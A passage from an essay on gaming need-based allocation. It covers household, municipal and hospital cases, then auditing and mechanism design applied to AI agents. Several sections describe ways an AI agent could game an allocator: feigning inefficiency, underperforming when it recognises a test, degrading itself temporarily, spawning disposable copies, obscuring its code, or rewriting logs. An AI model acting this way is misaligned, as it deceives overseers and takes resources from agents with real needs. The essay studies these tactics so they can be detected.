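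About six months later, a separate national survey asked some 290,000 households what they owned. The survey had no effect on benefits, though people may have feared that it did. About 11% of households reported owning a flat-screen television. Where the government had asked about televisions, the share was 1.7 percentage points lower (standard error 0.5), a relative difference of about 15%. After a correction for testing four questions, this result is significant only if the analysis also adjusts for earlier differences between districts. The other three questions had no detectable effect. A year later, the gap in reported televisions had shrunk to 0.4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

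For television ownership to have really dropped by 15% in six months, sales would have had to fall by 61%. Retailers' records instead showed an estimated 5% rise, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change, and the researchers could rule out a fall of more than about 4%. They concluded that misreporting explained at least 96% of the drop in reported ownership.

Sales figures would not show that a household had lent its old television to a relative before the interview. But the stories Banerjee and colleagues heard were about people who threw a tarp over the television or the motorcycle when they saw the interviewers coming. In the terms used here, that is a false need, because the family still has its television and can watch it.

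People may have lied about televisions and not the other items because that lie helped more. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that denying a television would have raised many owners' chance of qualifying by about 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for a lie about any of the others. Rooms and toilets are also hard to hide, because interviewers usually walk through the house. SIM cards are easy to hide, but people don't seem to have hidden them, perhaps because nearly everyone has one and it is not much of a sign of wealth. The researchers describe this explanation as speculative.

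### Officials who learned the formula

Colombia used a similar test in the 1990s, but the formula became known. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the test's records for about 18 million people in towns and cities. Each family received a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, and urban families scoring 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and software, while municipalities interviewed the families and processed their answers.

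At first, many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify, and many local politicians held more interviews around election time. Sometime after July 1997, municipal officials learned how the software calculated the score. A sharp break then appeared in the distribution of scores at exactly 47, the eligibility limit, with far more families scoring just low enough to qualify than just too high. Household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had anything to gain from a low score, show no such break.

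Camacho and Conover also looked for municipalities where unusually many families had almost identical answers in the same month. Of these families, 97% scored below 47, and 91% of the suspicious scores came from interviews held after 1997. The 97% is partly to be expected, because the interviewers concentrated on poor neighbourhoods, where many families would have scored below 47 anyway. The break at exactly 47 is harder to explain innocently. Camacho and Conover found that neither changes in the economy nor better targeting of poor neighbourhoods could have produced it.

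The recorded scores mostly matched the recorded answers, so whoever lowered the scores had usually changed the answers and let the software calculate the scores from them. A few municipalities were less careful and recorded many scores of zero, which no set of answers can produce.

Camacho and Conover mainly suspect local politicians, who could win votes by getting more people insured. The break was larger where mayoral elections were close, and there are signs that it was smaller where more people read newspapers. The version published in 2011 calls the behaviour corrupt. This doesn't rule out lying by the families themselves, and there were stories of people hiding their belongings or borrowing and lending children. Borrowing a child is the closest thing in these cases to temporary degradation, because the child really is in the house on the day of the interview and goes home afterwards.

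### Intensive care as a place in the queue

In the United States in the 2000s, about 6,000 people a year received a liver transplant, while more than 2,000 died waiting for one. The rules were meant to put the sickest patients first. Until March 2002, patients in intensive care went ahead of everyone else, and the hospital's own transplant centre could arrange the admission. According to newspaper reports, some of the "intensive care" patients at the University of Illinois spent their weekends at home, and one was having dinner in a restaurant when he heard a liver was available. The university had to pay two million dollars.

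Centres could also put patients on the list years before they needed a liver, because waiting time counted towards priority. Another part of the score depended on the centre's judgement of how much fluid had built up in a patient's abdomen. People in the field widely believed that most centres gave almost everyone a high score for this, but there are no data to confirm it.

From 1 March 2002, a score based on three blood tests determined a patient's priority for a liver, and being in intensive care no longer counted. *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (Snyder, 2010) compared the year before the change with the year after, using records of more than 10,000 transplants. The share of recipients who came from intensive care fell from 24.4% to 13.4%. Recipients became slightly sicker over the same period, with their average score rising from 18.3 to 20.0, so one would have expected intensive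 care to become more common.

The drop was largest where centres competed. A donated liver was first offered within one of 50 local areas, 23 of which had only one transplant centre. A centre with no local rivals has less to gain from moving a patient up the list, because that patient mostly overtakes the centre's own patients. In single-centre areas, the share from intensive care fell from 13.8% to 10.4%, while in areas with several centres it fell from 26.8% to 14.1%. Each additional centre was associated with a further fall of 3.6 percentage points (standard error 0.7). Snyder's other estimates range from 3.3 to 4.8.

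The health of the patients in intensive care also suggests gaming. Before the change, intensive-care patients who received livers had an average score of 26.0 in areas with several centres and 29.4 in areas with one, so competing centres had been admitting healthier people. Afterwards the averages were 31.3 and 30.7. This pattern is less certain than the fall in admissions, because it is not statistically significant in one of the stricter analyses. Snyder also warns against concluding that competition caused the gaming, since areas with many centres may differ in other ways.

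Surprisingly, Snyder found no evidence that livers had been going to the wrong patients. The change in how sick recipients were did not detectably vary with the number of centres. Snyder attributes this to competing centres each moving their own sickest patients into intensive care, so that their efforts cancelled out. If all ten agents make false claims, those claims also cancel out, but an agent with a genuine need then loses its compensation. The sickest liver patients seem to have kept their priority, probably because centres chose them first and because the old rules ranked patients within intensive care by clinical scores. The competition still led to a lot of unnecessary intensive care.

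Exaggerating need by putting a patient in intensive care wastes more than lying about a television, because the patient occupies a scarce bed while being less ill than the placement implies. The useless loops that Ghodsi and colleagues describe in a search company's programs also used up scarce resources, because they kept the processors busy. This is only an anecdote about one company, but it is the closest computing parallel to the hospitals.

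### Why people usually lie instead

Rewarding need can change more than what gets recorded. Snyder cites research that separates hospitals' "nominal" responses to prices, such as recording a more lucrative diagnosis, from "real" responses, such as treating patients differently. Dafny found in 2005 that hospitals changed their diagnoses when payments rose, with little sign of longer stays, more procedures or better survival. But Gruber and Owings found in 1996 that obstetricians performed more caesarean sections when these paid better. Those operations were real changes, although to the patients rather than to the doctors who were paid.

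Heart transplants offer a closer example of need created to satisfy a rule. A patient's place on the American waiting list depended on their treatment, and the higher priority levels required particular treatments, such as a catheter in the artery that leads to the lungs. A doctor could therefore "treat your priority" as well as your illness, according to *gaming waiting list for heart transplant* (2016), another post on the market-design blog. According to a 2013 editorial quoted in the post, the levels were defined this way partly to protect the system from gaming. If a doctor inserts a catheter only to move a patient up the list, a rule meant to prevent false claims has led to a real but unnecessary procedure. The post gives no figures for how often this happened.

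Snyder also describes a 2004 heart transplant study by D. Scanlon (not the philosopher), Hollenbeak and colleagues. Until 1999, patients in areas with more transplant centres were more likely to be in the most urgent category when they received a heart. That pattern disappeared once the criteria for the category became less subjective. The study used aggregate data, so it could not show whether gaming had changed who received a heart.

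The clearest example of people making themselves worse off comes from England and Scotland in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when windows were taxed as a visible sign of wealth and people boarded them up and lived in the dark. Such a tax gives people the same reason to look poor as a payment for poverty does. It depended on a single feature that anyone could count from the street, whereas the Indonesian test used 34 features and a secret formula. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that simple rules may cause more real distortion, and mention the charity GiveDirectly, which at first chose recipients by whether they had a thatched roof.

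Comparing the cases suggests that people do whatever is easiest, though none of these studies tested this.

| Sign of need | Easy to fake? | Cheap to change for real? | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| No television (Indonesia) | Yes, by hiding it | No | Reported fewer televisions |
| Few rooms or no modern toilet (Indonesia) | No | No | Nothing detectable |
| Poverty score of 47 or less (Colombia) | Yes, for officials | No | Changed the answers |
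| Severe liver disease (United States) | Yes, with a bed in intensive care | No | Admitted healthier patients |
| Few windows (England and Scotland) | No | Yes | Boarded up windows |

The SIM cards don't fit neatly, because people could have hidden them and apparently didn't. That may be because they were likely to gain less from hiding them.

An agent that controls its own settings is in a similar position to the owner of a house with too many windows. If the allocator only asks about its efficiency, the agent can lie. If the allocator measures its efficiency, lying may not work, but the agent can slow itself down for an hour and lose almost nothing. The Indonesian result is therefore weak evidence that agents would refrain from real changes, because it shows only that people wouldn't go without a television to look poor when they could hide it.

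The cases also differ in who exaggerated the need. Indonesian households exaggerated their own, but in Colombia the main suspects were politicians, and in the United States the transplant centres that admitted the patients did it. Such intermediaries handle many claims, so they have more reason to study the rule, and they don't have to experience the need they report. Medical ethics and non-profit status did not stop centres from gaming the liver list, even though there were few competitors and a patient's life could be at stake. For artificial agents, the obvious intermediaries are owners and developers.

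Keeping the formula secret may protect an allocator less from agents than it protected the Indonesian government from households. A family that is tested once every three years learns little about the formula. An agent that applies for computing power every hour could change one setting at a time and see how its share changes. It might then work out the formula without needing someone to reveal it, as the Colombian officials did.

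### Language models that ask for energy

Experiments with AI agents have only begun to touch on this. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) puts five language models in a simulated economy where every token (a word or piece of a word) they generate uses energy, and larger models use more per token. A model gains energy by answering multiple-choice questions correctly. If it runs out, it shuts down and can restart only if another model donates energy. In each of 30 rounds, the models recommend actions to one another, then each one attempts a question, donates energy or does nothing.

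The researchers told the models either to maximise their own energy or to maximise the group's total, and ran each version five times. In the basic version with selfish goals, no model donated anything. The three smaller models stayed active throughout and earned between 1.1 and 1.4 units of energy for every unit they spent. The two largest, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, earned about 0.6 and 0.4 units, and shut down in every run.

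With the shared goal, the other models kept reviving the two largest, which received 59 donations over the five runs, while no other model received more than three. Qwen3.5-9B stayed active for about 10 rounds instead of 5. The most generous model, Gemma4-E4B, used 29% of its actions for donations and shut down at least once in two of the five runs, which it had never done before. No model earned as much energy as it spent. Energy went to the models that made the worst use of it, as it would to the reversed utility monster, even though nobody had imposed a compensation rule.

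The donors seem to have responded to shutdowns rather than to inefficiency itself. When Hansen and colleagues charged every model the same price per token, the two largest were still the least efficient overall, but no model shut down and none donated.

Some models asked for donations under both the shared and the selfish goals. Asking can make sense when the goal is shared, because the model may plan to use the energy on a question that brings a large reward for everyone. It is harder to justify under selfish goals, and in the basic version it got the models nothing.

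Another version let models spend 10 units of energy to sabotage a question, so that nobody earned anything for answering it. Only Qwen3-8B did this, four times, and only with the selfish goal. The low count is weak evidence that the models were unselfish, because sabotage also used up the model's turn, so a model that cared only about its own energy had good reason to avoid it. A subtler sign of selfishness was that models with selfish goals more often recommended the same question to several others while avoiding it themselves. Those who answered it correctly would then have to split the reward.

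The experiment does not show whether a model would manufacture a need. A model could burn energy on pointless reasoning until it shut down and the others revived it. But the models that received donations had no reason to do this, because they had been told to maximise the group's energy. The models with a selfish reason had nobody to donate to them. The two largest models used less energy per round when donations were available. All five models were small, and Hansen and colleagues caution that different prompts or stronger models might lead to different behaviour.

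In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) used newer commercial models in a setting closer to a shared pool of computing power. Sixteen agents, each with one job to finish, chose between two simulated servers. When a server received too many requests, it picked among them by lottery, so an agent gained nothing by appearing needy.

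The results still bear on how manufactured need might spread. In one test, nine agents had jobs left, and one server had room for six jobs and the other for two. After the agents learned that the larger server was working again, all nine copies of Claude Haiku 5.5 chose it in each of 24 trials, so only six jobs got done when eight were possible. Agents built on the same model may also simultaneously discover the same way of looking needy. If so, a group of ten could go from honest claims to ten inflated ones without the gradual spread that might warn an allocator.

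Neither experiment tests whether an agent would degrade itself for compensation, and it is unclear whether anyone has tested this. *The Energy Society* would need only a few changes to do so. The models would keep their selfish goals, an automatic payment would replace voluntary donations, and each model could turn on a setting that made its own tokens more expensive, then turn it off at any time. The researchers could then compare how often models used the setting with and without the payment, and check whether they turned it off after being paid.

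## Checking whether a need is real and where it came from

An allocator that suspects exaggeration can check a claim before granting it. When agent 2 applies for 50 extra units, the allocator can ask whether the agent needs them now, whether it will keep needing them, and how the need arose. Each question requires different evidence, and a claim can pass one check and fail another.

### Three questions

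The allocator can check whether a need exists now by giving the agent some ordinary work and measuring how many units it uses. This exposes an agent that falsely claims to be inefficient, unless the agent works inefficiently on purpose. AI systems may be able to recognise a test and do this. The test also can't reveal that an agent has degraded itself, whether permanently or only until the test is over, because the agent really is inefficient when tested.

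To find out whether a need will last, the allocator has to measure it more than once. Temporary degradation is profitable because a one-hour test determines the payment for a whole month. Suppose the allocator instead tests agent 2 at random times and pays in proportion to how often it finds the need. An agent that adopts a 50-unit need for half the month then receives 25 units for it on average, which is as much as the need uses up. It ends up 2.5 units worse off than if it had done nothing. Random testing works only if the agent cannot tell when a test is coming.

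Repeated observation can also reduce what an agent gains by pretending. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) models a regulator that subsidises sustainable choices, such as taking public transport, and adjusts the subsidy to each person's preferences. A traveller who would happily take the train might pretend to prefer driving to get a larger subsidy. In earlier models, the traveller could just report a false preference. Here the regulator infers preferences from a series of choices, so the traveller has to keep driving and receives no subsidy for those trips. Araldo and colleagues prove that this limits the gain from pretending, and that the maximum gain shrinks as the types of traveller become harder to tell apart. An artificial agent would give up less by pretending if it could work slowly where the allocator observes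 it and do its real work elsewhere.

A temporary need may still be genuine. If agent 3's memory chip fails and its owner replaces it a week later, the agent's need was real for that week. The allocator should therefore use evidence about a need's duration to decide how long to compensate for it, but such evidence is a poor reason to reject a claim outright.

A need's provenance is the record of how, when and by whose decision it arose. An agent that has permanently deleted a useful routine will qualify as needy on every test of its present and future efficiency. Only its history distinguishes it from an agent whose developers never wrote the routine.

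| Form of manufactured need | Does it exist now? | Will it last? | How did it arise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False need, only claimed | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it if the records are complete |
| False need, acted out during the test | Misses it | Catches it if the agent cannot keep up the act | Catches it if the records show what the agent can do |
| Temporary degradation | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it if the records show the change |
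| Lasting real degradation | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the records show the change |
| Costly requirement | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the records show the change |

### How often the allocator must catch a false claim

Checks use resources too, so an allocator may want to audit only some claims. Suppose again that none of the ten agents has a genuine need and that agent 2 falsely claims a need of 50 units under the cost-covering rule. It receives 145 units instead of 100, a gain of 45. Let p be the probability that the allocator detects the false claim.

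If a caught agent loses its whole share, agent 2 can expect 145 × (1 − p) units from lying. Honesty is better if this is less than 100, which requires

p > 45 / 145 ≈ 31%

If a caught agent only has to repay its gain, it ends up with 100 units, the same as if it had been honest, so no detection rate below 100% will deter it. In general, if an agent gains g by lying and, when caught, must repay g and lose a further f, the allocator must catch it with a probability above g / (g + f) to deter it.

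If audits recognise only 60% of false needs, the allocator must audit about 52% of claims, rather than 31%, to catch 31% of the false ones. It must also catch larger false claims more often. A false claim of 200 units would bring agent 2 a gain of 180, so the allocator would have to catch it 64% of the time. Under the equal-outcome rule, an agent that pretends its efficiency has dropped to 0.01 receives about 917 units, and the allocator would have to catch it 89% of the time.

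An agent is even harder to deter when other agents lie. If the other nine all get away with false claims of 50 units, agent 2 receives 55 units if it is honest and 100 if it lies. It still gains 45 by lying, but it has less to lose if caught, so the required audit rate rises from 31% to 45%. An allocator would therefore need more audits to stop widespread cheating than to prevent it.

Taking away a cheat's whole share is a harsh penalty, and mistakes are likely. An audit could wrongly classify a cautious request as a lie, or agent 1's real need as false. Agent 1's blind user would then lose the service altogether.

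The calculation also assumes that the agent still has its share when the allocator acts. If agent 2 has already used 100 of its 145 units by then, it has had as much as an honest agent would get, and even certain detection will not deter it. A disposable copy has even less to lose. An agent might start a copy that joins the pool for a day, claims a need, passes on the results of its work and then deletes itself, so a ban on future claims would not deter the copy.

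*Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) examines what an allocator can do when penalties are weak. Several agents compete for a prize, and the allocator learns the truth about the winner only afterwards, when it can destroy a fraction c of the winner's benefit. If it awards the prize to whoever makes the strongest claim, every agent makes the strongest claim possible, because an honest agent with a weak claim has almost no chance of winning, while a liar has a fair chance and keeps part of the prize even after the penalty.

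To make honesty worthwhile, the allocator must give the weakest honest claim at least 1 − c times the chance it gives the strongest, where c is the share of the prize the allocator can take back. If it can take back 30%, the weakest claimant must have at least 70% of the strongest claimant's chance. When there are many agents, the best rule is to shortlist everyone who claims to be above a threshold, add a random selection of the others, and draw the winner by lot. For disposable copies, c is close to zero, so the rule becomes little more than a lottery among all claimants.

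### Checking only the strongest claim

If the allocator can check claims before it decides, it may need to check only one of them, or none. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, consider an allocator with a single item that every agent wants. Each agent knows how valuable it would be, from the allocator's point of view, to give the item to that agent. The allocator can find this out only through a check, which is perfectly accurate but costly, and nobody can pay anyone else. The best procedure is what Ben-Porath and colleagues call a favoured-agent mechanism:

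1. The allocator chooses one agent as the default recipient and sets a threshold.
2. Every agent reports how valuable it would be to give it the item, and the allocator subtracts the cost of checking that agent.
3. If none of the other agents' results exceeds the threshold, the default recipient gets the item without a check.
4. If at least one does, the allocator checks whichever agent has the highest result, including the default recipient. That agent gets the item if its report was true, and another agent gets it otherwise.

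No agent gains by lying. An ordinary agent can win only if the allocator checks its report. The default recipient wins without a check only when the other agents' reports are low, and it cannot influence those reports.

The argument for the mechanism starts from the simplest rule that keeps reports honest, which is always to check the highest one. This wastes resources when even the highest report is worth less than a check, so the allocator does better to hand out the item unchecked then. If the unchecked item always goes to the same agent, the allocator can also skip the check when only that agent has a high report, because that agent would have received the item anyway.

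Suppose the ten agents compete for a spare machine. The value of giving it to any of them is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and a check costs 8. The formula of Ben-Porath and colleagues then gives a threshold of 32 after subtracting the cost of the check, so another agent has to report more than 40 to trigger one. With only two agents, the allocator would avoid checking about 40% of the time. With ten, at least one of the other nine will almost always report more than 40, so the default hardly matters, but the allocator still makes only one check instead of ten.

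Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that the mechanism gives agents an incentive to make themselves harder to check. This weakness is particularly relevant to agents that can edit themselves. Other things being equal, the best default recipient is the agent that costs most to check, because the allocator checks that agent least often. If agent 2 raised the cost of checking it from 8 to 18, perhaps by rewriting its code so that engineers could hardly read it, it would become the default recipient, and the other agents would have to report more than 50 instead of 40. An allocator could avoid rewarding this by ignoring differences in checking costs that agents can influence.

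Ben-Porath and colleagues also consider fines. If the item is worth 1 to an agent and a caught liar pays a fine of F, the allocator needs to carry out each check with a probability of only 1 / (1 + F). Agent 2's possible loss of 100 units is about 2.2 times its gain of 45, so the probability is again 31%. Fines let the allocator deter lying with fewer checks, but only among agents that have something to lose. The best mechanism is therefore more likely to favour an agent that fines hardly affect, such as a disposable copy.

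A perfect check in this model establishes how valuable it would be to give an agent the item, but not how that value arose. An agent that had deliberately made itself needy would report its condition truthfully, pass the check and receive the item.

### Relying less on data that agents can change

An allocator that cannot check individual claims may have to rely on measurements that agents can influence. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, argue that it should give such data less weight than accuracy alone would suggest. In their model, adapted here to need,

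measured need = true need + m × weight × gaming ability

The weight is how much the allocation rises with each unit of measured need, and m is how easy the measurement is to manipulate. Agents exaggerate more when the weight is higher. The data become unreliable because some agents are better at exaggerating than others. If every agent exaggerated by the same amount, as ten copies of one model might, the allocator could subtract that amount from every measurement.

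Suppose the allocator first studies agents that have no reason to exaggerate and finds that a weight of 1 is accurate. Once it pays on that basis, agents exaggerate, and a lower weight fits the new data better. The allocator keeps adjusting until the weight it uses also best fits the resulting data. In Frankel and Kartik's example, this happens at 0.7.

They prove that the allocator should choose a still lower weight, say 0.6. Because 0.7 was the best fit for the data, a small reduction causes very little misallocation, but it noticeably reduces exaggeration and so improves the data. The allocator must then keep the weight at 0.6, which is difficult because the improved data might support a weight of 0.75. If agents expect the allocator to raise the weight, they will go back to exaggerating.

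In the ten-agent example, a cost-covering rule with a weight of 0.6 would pay 30 units for a measured need of 50. A false claim would then bring in 27 units instead of 45. But if agent 1's need is real, it would have 77 units left for its work, while the others would each have 97. Frankel and Kartik judge allocations only by their average accuracy, so an allocator that cares especially about agents like agent 1 might prefer a higher weight. Their model also assumes that manipulation leaves the true trait unchanged. If an agent really degrades itself, the measurement is accurate and there is no inflated figure to correct.

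Fixed cut-offs give agents near the line a particularly strong reason to exaggerate, as the pile-up of Colombian poverty scores at 47 showed. Li and Qiu (2026), in *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, study how a planner should respond when agents can inflate the evidence at a cost. The planner wants the resources to go to the most deserving agents but also counts the effort that agents waste on exaggeration. Li and Qiu show that the best rule sorts agents into ranges of three kinds:

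- In some ranges, exaggerating costs an agent more than it could gain, so the planner can rank agents strictly by the evidence.
- In others, the planner partly randomises who gets the resource, so that nobody has a reason to exaggerate.
- In the rest, the planner ranks agents strictly and accepts that they will exaggerate.

It is never best to randomise just enough to reduce exaggeration without eliminating it.

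Li and Qiu find that when there are many agents and enough items for a fixed share of them, the planner should randomise around the cut-off. Suppose that agents with a measured need above 50 points get a machine, and that each point of exaggeration loses an agent a tenth of what a machine is worth to it. An agent whose true need is 41 gains by exaggerating just enough to pass 50. If the chance of getting a machine instead rises steadily from zero at 45 points to certainty at 55, each extra point raises that chance by at most a tenth, which only offsets the loss from exaggerating, so agents no longer gain by it. The drawback is that some agents at 47 points get a machine while some at 53 do not.

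Randomising still helps when there is only one item and a very large number of agents. The best rule is then close to giving the item to the agent with the strongest evidence, but a lottery among the few strongest claimants is noticeably better for the planner than always choosing the strongest, because those claimants would otherwise waste the most effort.

These results depend on agents losing something when they exaggerate. If an agent lost only a thousandth of the machine's value for each point it exaggerated, the chance of getting a machine would have to rise over a range of 1,000 points to remove the incentive. So if agents lost almost nothing by exaggerating, the planner would have to choose between widespread exaggeration and a rule that barely responds to need.

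### Providing the service instead of the units

The allocator could also make false claims less attractive by giving aid in kind, supplying what the agent needs instead of units it can use for anything. If the allocator runs agent 1's speech model itself instead of giving the agent 50 units to run it, agent 1 still has 95 units for its work.

Agent 2 now has little reason to lie. If it falsely claims the same need, it gets 95 units and a speech model it has no use for, so it loses 5 units instead of gaining 45. The same applies if it makes itself dependent on the model for the assessment and then restores itself, because it cannot use the leftover service for anything else.

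Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani (2026), in *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands*, analyse a similar case. They mention a charity that received more than 7,000 requests for protective equipment within three weeks during the COVID-19 pandemic and distributed supplies according to what health facilities said they needed. In their model, supplies help an agent up to its true need, and any excess is a burden. If the planner gives agents what they ask for, up to a fixed limit, none of them gains by misstating its need, so the planner does not have to check their requests. But an agent can nearly always find a use for more general computing power, so under this rule every agent would ask for the limit.

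Aid in kind also fails to deter false claims if the service is useful to agents without the need. Li and Qiu cite a 2005 report by the US Government Accountability Office that applicants for public housing had underreported their income and hidden assets. Subsidised housing is aid in kind, but most people would like to have it. The same problem can arise on a smaller scale if the service replaces something the agent already uses its own units for. If agent 2 spends 20 of its units on speech, a speech model provided free lets it use those units for other work. After a false claim, it has the equivalent of 115 units, a gain of 15.

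Suppliers may cheat too. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk mention a vendor that made about $106,000 by tampering with the contents of more than 55,000 food baskets meant for Syria. Similarly, an owner could exploit a compensation rule by selling its own agent an overpriced image service, unless the allocator chooses the supplier.

Aid in kind does nothing to prevent real degradation. If agent 2 makes itself permanently dependent on a speech model, it ends up equally well off whether the allocator provides the model or the units to run it. The allocator also has no obvious service to provide when an agent uses more computing power at every step of its work, as under the equal-outcome rule. It could offer a repair, such as reinstalling a deleted routine, but it would first have to know that the agent once had that routine.

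### What an agent's history can show

Artificial agents could leave much better evidence of this than people do. The economists discussed above do not consider claimants whose past versions are saved, so this is an inference from how software works. Developers commonly keep code in a version-control system, which stores each change along with its date and the account that made it. The history might show that agent 2 used its own account to delete its routine for shrinking pictures two days before the assessment, or that a developer removed the routine a year earlier, before the compensation rule existed.

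The allocator could then run the versions from before and after the deletion on the same pictures. If the old version uses 100 units and the new one uses 150, the deletion accounts for all of the extra 50. Doctors can compare a patient's records from before and after an injury, but they cannot retest the patient as they were before it.

The allocator could use copies of an agent to test the dependence condition for manufactured need, which is that the agent would not have made the change without the payment. Suppose it starts 200 copies of agent 2 as it was the day before the deletion, and tells half that the rule pays for inefficiency and half that it does not. If 90 of the first hundred delete the routine and only 4 of the others do, the payment is very likely the reason. If about 90 in each group delete it, the agent probably had some other reason, such as privacy. A medical board could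 not run this experiment on a person. Even with agents, the result would be misleading if the copies realised they were in an experiment, or if the allocator failed to reproduce what the agent knew at the time.

The records may be incomplete. An agent can lower its efficiency without editing any code, for example by disconnecting its store of saved results or moving to a slower machine. If training has spread a tendency across millions of weights, the history may contain the old and new weights but no readable explanation of the difference. An agent with enough access, or its owner, could also delete or rewrite entries. Keeping the log with an outside party that only adds entries would make tampering harder, but the log would still miss changes made before it began or on machines it does not cover.

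Even a complete log would not establish the agent's motive. The entry for the deletion might read "removed to protect users' privacy", but the agent wrote that note and may have known that the allocator would see it. Trials with copies are better evidence because they test what the agent does under different conditions, but they may be inconclusive for agents like agent 7, which stalls because of a habit it acquired in training. What the allocator should do once it knows where a need came from is a separate question, about responsibility.

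### Learned signs of need

An agent's own account of its needs is weaker evidence than its history, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone. A language model learns to produce text from human writing, which includes many descriptions of pain, exhaustion and unmet need. Further training can reinforce whatever users respond to. If the model then produces a plea for more computing power, it may be repeating a pattern that works on people.

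The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch discuss a problem of this kind for sentience, the capacity to feel, in an essay republished by York University's news site, YFile (2023). They call it the "gaming problem": a non-sentient system uses human-generated training data to mimic behaviour likely to persuade people that it is sentient. They stress that the system need not intend to deceive.

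Their main example is LaMDA, a Google language model that told the engineer Blake Lemoine it was afraid of being switched off, which it said would be like death. When a person says this, it is good evidence of fear. But LaMDA's training data contained a lot of information about which descriptions of feelings people find believable, so the same words from LaMDA don't count as evidence. A system might also have a reason to say such things whether or not it feels anything. For example, it might aim for high satisfaction scores when users are happier believing it is sentient.

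The same objection applies to physical behaviour. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that makes pained facial expressions when a trainee doctor presses too hard. The robot only registers the pressure and produces an expression modelled on a typical human response. Andrews and Birch conclude that its expressions are not evidence of pain.

The problem does not arise in the same way with animals. Researchers treat tending a wound, or giving up something valued to avoid a harmful stimulus, as a sign of pain in an animal. Octopuses and crabs have not learned from human writing which signs people find convincing. Birch makes the same point about mice in IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*.

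Andrews and Birch propose looking for "deep architectural features" that an AI system cannot game, such as the kinds of computation it performs. They admit that nobody yet knows which features to look for, because current theories of consciousness rest on evidence from humans. They suggest studying animals in which sentience may have evolved independently, such as octopuses and bees, to find out which features are essential. Babic and Wilson are more pessimistic and argue that we are unlikely to establish in the foreseeable future whether the present kind of AI system is conscious.

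How much this matters to an allocator depends on the outcome it tries to equalise. If the outcome is the number of pictures an agent describes, the allocator can count the pictures and the units used, without knowing whether the agent feels anything. The agent may still underperform deliberately, but the allocator can ignore its pleas. If the outcome is the agent's own well-being, the allocator has no such count. Even an agent that can edit itself might then need to change only how it describes its feelings. Reading its code could show that someone had added an instruction to complain, but finding no such instruction would not show that the complaints were sincere, because the agent could have learned them in training.

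## Where to draw the line of responsibility

Even if the records show that agent 2 deleted its own routine to collect compensation, the allocator still has to decide whether agent 2 should lose its claim for doing so. Egalitarian philosophers have argued since the 1980s about which disadvantages people should bear themselves, and each answer sets a different responsibility cut-off.

Agents 2 and 8 can each delete the same routine, which permanently halves their efficiency. Agent 2 does it deliberately, to keep the extra computing power in reserve for urgent jobs of another kind. Agent 8 does it because its training disposed it to do so wherever an allocator compensates for need, and it has never considered the choice. If only one of them has done this, the equal-outcome rule gives that agent about 182 of the 1,000 units, while an allocator who holds it responsible would treat it as fully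 efficient and give it 100. The philosophers wrote about people, so the verdicts on these agents are inferences from their principles.

### Tastes and powers

Dworkin compensates people for handicaps but not for expensive tastes because he counts tastes and ambitions as part of the person, and physical and mental powers as part of the person's circumstances. Louis, who has cultivated a taste for claret and plovers' eggs, therefore gets no special allowance. As Clayton (2000) explains in *The Resources of Liberal Equality*, the envy test supports this refusal, because a division of resources can pass it even if people's welfare is unequal.

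Dworkin makes an exception for cravings, which he counts as handicaps. These are tastes that people wish they did not have, because the tastes interfere with what they want to do with their lives and bring frustration or pain. On Cohen's reading, Dworkin's reason is that the person does not identify with the craving.

Agent 8's claim would then depend on its attitude to its own disposition. If it wants above all to describe pictures well and would remove the disposition if it could, the disposition resembles a craving. If it approves of the disposition, it must bear the result. Cohen objects that some people with cravings are too unreflective to form any wish about them, and that helping only the reflective ones seems unfair. Agent 8 may well have no attitude to its dispositions. An agent that can edit itself could also give itself a sincere wish to be rid of a disposition that brings it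 compensation, and leave the disposition in place.

Dworkin's distinction seems to favour compensating Agent 2, because it has lost a power rather than acquired a taste. But he sets the compensation for handicaps by asking what insurance people would have bought, and insurance deals with luck. He distinguishes brute luck, which a person could not have avoided, from option luck, which results from a gamble they chose to take. In Clayton's example, two people have the same chance of developing a debilitating condition and the same means to insure against it, but only one buys insurance. If both fall ill, many would say that the uninsured person is owed nothing as a matter of justice. Agent 2 has an even weaker claim, since it caused its loss on purpose and no sensible insurer covers deliberate losses.

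Dworkin's insurance may not favour inefficient claimants. Roemer and Trannoy (2013), in *Equality of opportunity*, imagine two people, one of whom gets only half as much out of wealth as the other. Before they know which of them they will be, they can insure against being the inefficient one. If their utility is the square root of wealth, they arrange for the efficient person to have two thirds of the wealth, because that person gets more out of it. The inefficient person would end up with more only if both people were much more averse to risk. When someone confronted Dworkin with this example in 1985, he replied that he would not use the insurance device in such cases. An allocator who did use it would remove the incentive to become inefficient, but would also penalise people with genuine handicaps.

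### Choice and luck

Cohen argues that Dworkin's distinction seems plausible only because it often coincides with the one between choice and luck. In his example, Fred loves fishing and can afford it, while Paul loves photography and cannot afford it. Paul hates fishing and could not have helped that. Dworkin sees no injustice, because Paul can afford to fish as easily as Fred can, but Cohen would subsidise Paul's photography. Cohen agrees with Dworkin about Louis, but his reason is that Louis chose to develop his tastes.

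Cohen applies the same test to powers. He sees no moral difference between someone who irresponsibly acquires an expensive taste and someone who irresponsibly loses a valuable resource. An agent therefore gains nothing by building an expensive preference into itself as a limit on its abilities. Whether agent 2 deletes its routine or adds a love of full-resolution pictures, it has chosen its extra need and has to meet that need without compensation.

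Agent 8's claim depends on whether it could have avoided the deletion. Cohen treats genuine choice as a matter of degree, so the more relevant information people had, the less cause they have for complaint. He gives no formula, but an allocator who thought agent 8 half responsible might give it half of the extra 82 units, for a total of about 141.

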